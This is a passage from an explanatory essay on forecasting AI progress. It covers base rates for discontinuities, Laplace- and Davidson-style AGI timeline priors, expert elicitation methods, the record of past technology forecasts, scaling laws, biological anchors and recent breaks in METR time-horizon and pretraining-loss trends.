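AI Impacts ran the largest search for past discontinuities, meaning jumps in a measured quantity far above what the earlier trend implied. It first collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from the public (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found data on 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

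AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early the progress came, compared with the earlier trend. Suppose a quantity was growing by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention has now taken it to 800. That is 100 years of growth in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and called a jump "large" if it was at least a hundred. It called a jump "robust" if its researchers judged the new point to be well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

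Researchers found 88 jumps in 38 trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines the ten events and their likely causes. Some happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later, but it could not fly nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record liner, so the record for crossing speed jumped in a single day even though aeroplanes had improved gradually over years. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, because a missile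 that coasts for most of its flight has to move extremely fast to get across at all. Grace notes that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the missile jump.

Other jumps followed discoveries in physics. Chemists took about a thousand years to raise the power of explosives from roughly half that of TNT to twice that, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Their development was also exceptionally well funded, with the Manhattan Project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Another large jump apparently happened because one designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a much larger ship would be a good idea. His steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years.

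These cases give two possible base rates, and the right one depends on the question. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, but such jumps supplied about 14% of all progress. A forecast of whether a given measure of AI will jump a century ahead of its trend next year should start near 0.1%, or about 1% for the next decade. The 14% figure is the starting point for estimating whether a given level of performance will be reached in such a jump, whenever that happens.

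Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes its counts as a loose upper bound. Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was one of the largest jumps in the collection for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

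A new method can also improve performance too little to count as a jump. AI Impacts found that the deep network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest was less than ten years ahead of the trend. The winning error rate fell about four times as much in 2012 as in 2011, but even a perfect score would have been slightly less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend was also only two years old. The survey is therefore a better guide to how often performance jumps than to how often methods change.

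Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect fast progress to continue. Many AI forecasters in 2025 instead expected a return to the slower trend.

### Events that have not happened yet

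An event that has never happened, such as the arrival of AGI, has no past cases to count. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

His rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Before seeing any evidence, it treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a known *p*, the chance of *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives

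∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

The chance of *n* failures is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* failures is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *m* more years will pass without success, given that *n* already have:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Subtracting this from 1 leaves the chance of success within the next *m* years:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

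AI became a field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years have passed without AGI, so the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. But someone could argue that the early decades are poor evidence, because computers were far too weak, and start the count in 2012, when deep learning took off. The chance is then 10/25, or 40%. The chance that a new method replaces neural networks altogether in the next ten years is also 40%, because that has not happened since 2012 either.

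The start date matters so much because Laplace's rule makes the very optimistic assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have estimated a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The estimates are just as optimistic for any other new project. By the same rule, a company that started work on a starship last year has an 83% chance of success within the next decade.

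In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to fix this. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson then asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for that person in 2021.

Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability chosen to suit the goal. If that probability is 1 in *X*, and the forecaster updates in the way Davidson preferred, the chance of success within the next *m* years becomes

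*m*/(*n* + *m* + *X* − 1)

This is Laplace's rule when *X* is 2. To choose a better value, Davidson considered broad classes of comparable projects, such as a serious scientific field's attempts to build an ambitious but feasible technology. Davidson favoured values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central choice.

With *X* at 300 and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4%. Moving the start to 2000 raises it only to 5%, whereas under Laplace's rule the same change would raise it from 20% to 43%. Davidson's estimate therefore depends little on the start date, but it does depend on *X*. Counting from 1956, the chance is about 1.5% when *X* is 1,000 and 9% when *X* is 100. Davidson acknowledged that the comparisons used to choose *X* were highly subjective.

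A calendar year is also a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining trials by growth in researchers' total working time or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were rising quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many trials. With central values for the other inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% using researchers' time and 15% using computing power. Davidson combined all these versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

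Davidson gave that figure in 2021 as a starting point to be adjusted for what AI systems could do, and the systems have improved enormously since. Experts who took those improvements into account have given higher figures. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers in spring 2026 that imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, on a somewhat different definition. Davidson's method still supports the general conclusion that decades of failure are weak evidence that success is far off, unless people had good reason at the outset to expect the task to take centuries.

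### Changes that keep recurring

AI research has changed methods more than once, so a forecaster can estimate how often such changes happen. The simplest model assumes they occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is *r* per year, the chance of at least one change in the next *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

Suppose we count the success of deep learning in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024. That makes three changes in 14 years, and the chance of another within five years is 1 − *e*^(−15/14), or 66%. If only a new architecture counts, the transformer is the single case and the chance falls to 30%. Other ways of counting give other answers:

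| What counts as a paradigm change | Cases since 2012 | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models | 3 | 66% |
| The same, leaving out the 2012 success that starts the clock | 2 | 51% |
| A new architecture | 1 | 30% |
| A replacement for neural networks | 0 | 0% |

There is a good case for leaving out the 2012 success, because a count that starts at a success and includes it will overestimate how often successes occur. The 0% in the last row is clearly wrong, since something that has not happened in 14 years can still happen in the next five. Laplace's rule puts the chance of that at 5/20, or 25%.

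Agreeing on the definition would still leave most of the uncertainty. With only three cases, the usual 95% limits on the rate put the five-year chance between 20% and 96%. The rate may not be constant either. Spending on AI research has grown enormously, which should bring changes sooner, but researchers may have tried the easiest ideas first.

Such a rough estimate can still expose overconfidence. A safety researcher who assumes that the present method will last another ten years is taking a large risk, since the chance of a change in that time is 88% with three cases and 51% with one. Even for a replacement of neural networks, Laplace's rule gives 40%. An expert who puts the chance of a new architecture within five years at 2% may be right, but should be able to explain why change will be so much less frequent than in the last fourteen years. The estimate also gives the expert a baseline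 to beat, but it does not indicate which method will come next.

### Asking experts in rounds

When an estimate depends heavily on judgment, a forecaster might prefer to survey many experts systematically. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces to RAND.

A facilitator writes a question, such as "In what year will a new architecture replace the transformer in most leading models?", and sends it to a panel of experts who don't know who else is on it. Each expert answers alone. The facilitator then sends everyone the median answer and the range covering the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the experts may revise their dates, and those who remain outside the range explain why. The facilitator passes on their reasons without names, and the panel answers again. The rounds end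 when the answers stop changing, whether or not the experts agree.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one, but the method can't guarantee that experts revise their answers for good reasons. Suppose nine experts answer 2040 because they have all read the same survey, while a tenth answers 2029 after seeing an unreleased model they have promised to keep secret. The tenth expert can't explain the date. If this expert gives in and moves to 2037, the panel looks more certain but has lost its most useful information.

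Recent evidence on Delphi surveys is discouraging. *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) examined national surveys about science and technology. Such surveys often reinforce biases and can even push opinions further apart, according to *Delphi Paradox*, a summary by HSE, the Russian university behind the study. In separate work on transport, where Delphi surveys are a main forecasting tool, HSE reports that technology forecasts over fifty years were on average no more than 25% accurate, with the worst results in aviation and rail.

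### Giving better experts more weight

A Delphi panel usually treats its members as equals. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), that gives more weight to experts who have proved their skill. Before asking about the unknown quantity, the analyst asks each expert a set of test questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. The expert answers each with three numbers: a low value that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle value it should fall below half the time, and a high value it should exceed only 5% of the time.

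The analyst then scores each expert in two ways. The calibration score measures how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do this badly or worse by chance. Suppose that, over ten questions, one true answer falls below Anna's low value, one falls above her high value, and the other eight split evenly around her middle values. Her score is 0.83. For Ben, two answers fall below the low value, two fall above the high value, and the other six split evenly. His score is 0.10, because a well-calibrated expert would seldom miss four times out of ten.

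The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ones. If Ben's information score is twice Anna's, multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives Anna about 80% of the weight and Ben about 20%. The analyst applies these weights to the experts' answers to the real question. In the full method, anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

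Testing experts this way depends on the test questions being similar to the real one. Analysts can often write such questions about volcanoes or nuclear plant safety, because there are many past measurements that the experts don't remember. For a paradigm change in AI, there are only a few past cases, and every expert knows how they turned out. Analysts could instead ask experts to predict next year's chip prices or AI benchmark scores, but someone who is good at extending trends may be bad at judging when a trend will break.

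Poor test questions can make the combined forecast worse than a simple average. In the 2022 tournament, an analyst who weighted people by their records on political and economic questions would have favoured the superforecasters, even though the AI experts did better on all four questions about AI abilities.

### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

There are too few AI breakthroughs to show how well any of these approaches works, so several researchers have graded old forecasts of other technologies. Their results differ widely:

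| Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for the year 2000 | Eight judges rated it, on average, at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts up to 10 years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
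| 81 military forecasts from the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | The technology existed by then, with credit for partial success | 76% |

The 1967 list comes from *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight rate each item on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true down to "What were they thinking?". The panel gave high ratings to direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and low ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

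Kahn and Wiener called the hundred innovations very likely. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes that they probably expected 90–95% of them to happen. If they gave each one a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Their list was much more useful as a set of possibilities to prepare for than as a set of near-certainties.

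For the forecasts in the middle two rows, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared methods using a sample of about 300 forecasts. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's span, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Events were as likely to come early as late, so shifting all the predicted dates in one direction would not have made them more accurate.

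The 76% in the last row isn't directly comparable with the 14%, because the tests were quite different. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took its forecasts from five publications, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology had at least passed its tests as a working system, gone on sale or entered experimental use in any technologically developed country. Suppose somebody predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because they accepted early arrivals, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they required the drone to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

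Some of the military forecasts also covered opposing outcomes. One predicted that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship and another that no ground or air platform would have one, so one of the two was almost bound to be right. Kott and Perconti had also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing statements that a technology was possible into assertions that it would exist. That could make a cautious forecaster look better or worse than they deserved. Kott and Perconti (2025) still stood by the result in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, which put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

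The studies' findings agree more closely on which subjects are easiest to forecast. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information, such as sensors, and 65% for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. About 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that steady improvements in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967. These results support forecasts of AI's performance more than forecasts of a change of method, which may break with the existing trend.

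It is less clear how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) as a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues. It covered only forecasts at least ten years ahead and added subjects such as population and the economy. Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. Forecasts based on trends again did better than those based on expert opinion, and every method did better than an uninformed guess.

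The comparison with guessing is the most relevant finding here, but also one of the weakest. The chance of guessing correctly is easy to work out when a question lists its possible answers, but not for a claim that some technology will arrive in 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* calls the guessing models in both studies unconvincing. It also says that most old forecasts came without probabilities or any plan to check them, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

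All these studies also leave out forecasts that nobody can grade. Mullins started with 761 usable forecasts but could verify only 435. If 60% of those were right, the true share for the whole set could be anywhere from 34% to 77%. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to assess. Vagueness is especially common in predictions of new methods, because people who don't know what is coming can't describe it precisely. In one forecast from 1964, automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is still hard to say what would have made that true.

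The scores also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider failing to predict a technology as serious an error as predicting one that never arrives. Someone who made twenty correct forecasts about AI in 2016 but foresaw nothing like the transformer would get a perfect score in any of these studies.

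## Do trend lines hold through a change of method?

Studies of old technology forecasts found that extending a trend worked better than asking experts. This is the strongest argument against treating AI forecasts as guesswork. A forecaster may still predict performance well without knowing what the next invention will be, if inventions arrive often enough to keep performance on a steady trend. But the forecaster also has to know how far performance can stray from that trend when the method changes.

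### S-curves and Moore's law

A single method usually improves along an S-curve. Progress is slow while engineers work out the basics, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limits. Suppose each method raises performance tenfold in a decade before it stalls, and a successor takes over at about that time. Performance rises a thousandfold in thirty years even though each method's curve flattens. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the combined record looks close to a straight line.

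Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that held through changes of method. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept close to that pace for decades, while engineers replaced aluminium wiring with copper, changed the insulating materials, and reshaped the transistor from a flat device into a raised fin. A forecaster in 1975 could have predicted roughly how many transistors a chip would hold in 2015 without foreseeing any of these changes.

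Some trends in computing stopped because no new method arrived in time to continue them. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, also rose for decades, but it levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. A forecaster who had extended the clock-speed trend would have been badly wrong, even though transistor counts kept rising.

Averaging helps explain why some combined trends are so steady. If a decade of progress comes from about a hundred small, independent improvements, luck will typically change that number by about ten, or 10%, compared with about two, or 50%, if it comes from about four large ones. Chip companies also helped keep Moore's law steady by using it as a target and spending what they needed to meet it.

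### How forecasting errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far such trends can be trusted. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. Their model describes the logarithm of the cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

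Each year's value is last year's value plus an average change, *μ*, and a random shock, *n*. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old trend line.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, take the latest value and add *τ* times the average yearly change over the last *m* years. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same data, the average squared error divided by *K*² is

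(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the trend, and it shrinks with more data. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about *K*. The typical error ten years ahead is 7.7 times the size of a typical one-year shock with five years of data, and 3.7 times with 33 years.

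For example, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their price had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes with a typical shock of 0.15 on the log scale. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The formula gives

(32/30) × (17 + 17²/33) = 27.5

The typical error is therefore √27.5 × 0.15 = 0.79, which means a price about 2.2 times too high or too low.

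Farmer and Lafond then tested the model on past data by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because good years tended to follow good years. Once they allowed for this, the model's ranges matched the record well. Progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than the trend.

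With the same allowance, the typical error for solar modules in 2030 rises to a factor of 2.8, and the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18 a watt. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling them for roughly 10 cents a watt. The central forecast for that year was 27 cents, which was too high, but the actual price was inside the range.

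The model has no separate term for a change of method, so one appears as a large shock. The price of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, with a typical shock of 27%. DNA sequencing became cheaper even faster, but its typical yearly shock was a factor of 2.3. Laboratories switched to a new family of sequencing machines in the late 2000s. In general, technologies that improved faster did so less regularly.

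The test somewhat favored trends, because Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving. Someone forecasting in 1975 would not have known to leave out nuclear power, whose cost went up. For decades, experts also underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

Switching to another kind of trend line does little to prevent large forecast errors. The main alternative is Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one kind of trend line missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

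### What scaling laws predict

AI's most precise trend lines are scaling laws. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. As developers add computing power *C*, the loss *L* follows a curve of roughly this form:

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*L*₀ is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent *b* of 0.093 for transformers, which means ten times the computing power removes about 19% of the reducible error. They cite another study, which used different data and a different way of splitting up text, that found an exponent of 0.154, so the same increase would remove 30%.

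Developers can use such a curve to forecast the loss of a model they have not yet trained. In spring 2026 the Marin project, which trains models in the open, published a predicted loss of 2.252 before starting a large training run. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model did slightly better than predicted. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to old results, since nobody could adjust the prediction afterwards.

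A scaling law can still fail outside the range in which researchers measured it. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published laws for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Later work found that the team had recommended putting too little into data, partly because its models were small. The recommendation was close to the best choice at the sizes the team had tested, but it wasted more computing power as developers applied it to larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the corrected rule reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7.

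Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows how large this omission is with two OpenAI models whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability, while the reasoning model o3 scored 149.

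In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the progress that pretraining loss doesn't capture, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models are similar, a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would miss about half of the progress in capability.

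A loss forecast also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. A forecaster could have known GPT-5's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model could prove a theorem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's loss chart.

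### Where the gains in efficiency came from

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for a given performance, all between six and eight months. This agreement suggests a steady trend made up of many small improvements, which would be reliable because variations among them average out.

The breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues points the other way. Their measurements, extended to the computing budgets of 2023, imply these savings compared with an LSTM, the leading recurrent network:

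| Change | Saving in computing power |
|---|---|
| From recurrent networks to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The transformer accounts for 72% of the progress on a log scale. Its share would be about 41% using the figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite from the 2024 study of published models, 60-fold out of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress in algorithms as long periods of refinement and a few rare jumps.

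The transformer's share is so large because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents, so the LSTM needs an ever larger multiple of the transformer's computing power to match its loss. A likely reason is that an LSTM has to compress all earlier text into a summary of fixed size, which becomes a greater handicap as models get better at using distant context.

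If computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything. Measured against a plain transformer, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage and shows no progress. The apparent stream of discoveries may therefore be a single discovery whose value grows with spending. If so, a halt in the growth of computing power would also slow the apparent progress in algorithms.

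The 352-fold figure is fragile because it extrapolates from experiments on tiny models across a vast range of computing power. AI companies may also avoid the distortion if, as Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, they compare their methods every few months rather than with a design from 2012.

Since the transformer became dominant, improvements in training data seem to have mattered more than changes to the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly available model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This fits the picture of many small gains more closely. But they used modest training runs and fairly easy tests, so a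 design that helps only at very large scale would have shown little benefit.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential attempt to turn these trends into a date, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Cotra used comparisons with biology, known as anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra weighted the anchors, then estimated when somebody could afford the training run as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The median date was close to 2050.

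A simplified calculation shows why later inputs moved the date. If the training run would need 10³⁴ operations with the algorithms of 2020, it would need roughly 30 billion times as many as GPT-3, the largest well-known model of that year, which used about 3 × 10²³. Cotra assumed, roughly, that chip prices would halve every two and a half years, that the amount of computation algorithms need would halve at the same rate, and that budgets would double every two years. On those assumptions, effective computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year and reaches the required level in 27 years, in 2047. If the computing power used for training instead grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, which is closer to recent estimates, it takes nine years, until 2029.

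In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

The biological comparisons were the model's most controversial part, but they matter less when growth is faster. If the true requirement is a thousand times larger, the date is nearly eight years later at the slow rate and about two and a half years later at the fast one. The larger error was in the trends, which had seemed more solid.

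### Two breaks in the record

The time horizon became the best-known trend in AI after METR introduced it in March 2025. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and plotted the systems' success against the human times. A system's time horizon, as used here, is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with 50% reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

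At that rate, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend would have taken more than another year to reach 27 hours.

Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average. Doubling steadily every 3.6 months would have given 47 hours. METR changed its tasks and added harder ones during those months, so the first and last figures are not on quite the same scale, but the change would have had to inflate the result almost fourfold to explain the whole gap between seven hours and 27.

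The other break is in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

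This record may be unreliable. The sample of code is small, OpenAI changed how its models split up text during the period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Measures of what the models can do show no matching break in 2026. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* put the time horizon's doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, almost the same as the November figure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a tentative explanation from METR's researchers for the gap between perplexity and the capability measures. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

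The history of OpenAI's models looks somewhat like a series of S-curves. Pretraining stalled from 2023 to 2025, while reasoning models supplied most of the progress, and then picked up again. A trend line for pretraining alone would show three flat years and a sudden leap, whereas general capability rose much more steadily and changed pace once, around 2024.

### New methods, more resources or help from AI?

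The 2024 acceleration looks mostly like the result of a new training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, mainly in coding and mathematics. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, progress followed a single straight line. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not trained their models for those conditions. If more computing power had improved all capabilities equally, progress on the fourth measure should have sped up too.

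*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the change in the time horizon trend to about spring 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. One commenter suggests that Anthropic was already using a simpler form of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also cautions that several things changed in those months, including the use of more computing power for each answer.

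By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the research. *Notes*, METR's collection of informal research, summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher at Anthropic could do. Staff there were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, credits extra AI labour with roughly doubling the speed of progress, but thinks some of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier.

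nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If reasoning training caused the first speed-up and AI researchers the second, the industry as a whole should have sped up twice and now be moving at four times the original pace. It has sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have got the full benefit of the same method later.

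The acceleration in pretraining may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of accumulated human research and a large amount of new computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as the combined result of two years of research.

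If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the latest slope. From late 2022 to November 2026 the loss fell by about 0.19, or 0.05 a year, which is about twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one. Progress should then slow once the backlog is gone. If AI researchers caused the acceleration, the fast rate should continue or increase. The nine months of data after February 2026 can't distinguish between these explanations, but another year or two of results could.

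There were some warning signs before both breaks. METR's first report mentioned that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, although this was based on only six models. OpenAI's staff knew why pretraining had stalled, and outsiders knew that very large data centres were due in 2026. But observers found it much harder to tell how long a break would last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the speed-up might be a one-time effect of developers catching up on reinforcement learning, adding less than a year of progress in total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

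### How wide the error bands should be

Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of how surprising the 27 hours should have been. A seven-month doubling time is a yearly change of 1.19 on the natural log scale. In their data, the typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly improvement, which gives 0.92 here. With six years of data and a forecast 20 months ahead, the typical error is a factor of 5.7. A forecaster in March 2025 should therefore have predicted about seven hours, and probably between one and 41.

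Most of their technologies improved much more slowly than this, so the range is only a rough guide. METR's early results also lay close to a straight line, but six years of smooth progress was little evidence about the risk of a new training method, so it didn't justify a far narrower band. Judged against the wider band, the 27 hours is an ordinary error. The trend line was still useful because it ruled out both a standstill and a horizon of a thousand hours.

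The same problem applies to forecasts made now. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every seven months, it will reach about 290 hours in two years, or seven weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Not knowing which rate will continue creates a roughly tenfold range even without a new break in the trend, so a sensible forecast range would extend beyond both figures.

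Extrapolation is more reliable over short periods and when the method stays the same. Marin's developers could predict a loss closely because they were extending their own method by a known amount. A forecast of general capability a year ahead can still hold if the method changes, since other sources of progress may compensate, but it should allow for an error of at least a factor of three. Both kinds of forecast become much less reliable if computing power stops growing or if scores on the test are near the maximum.

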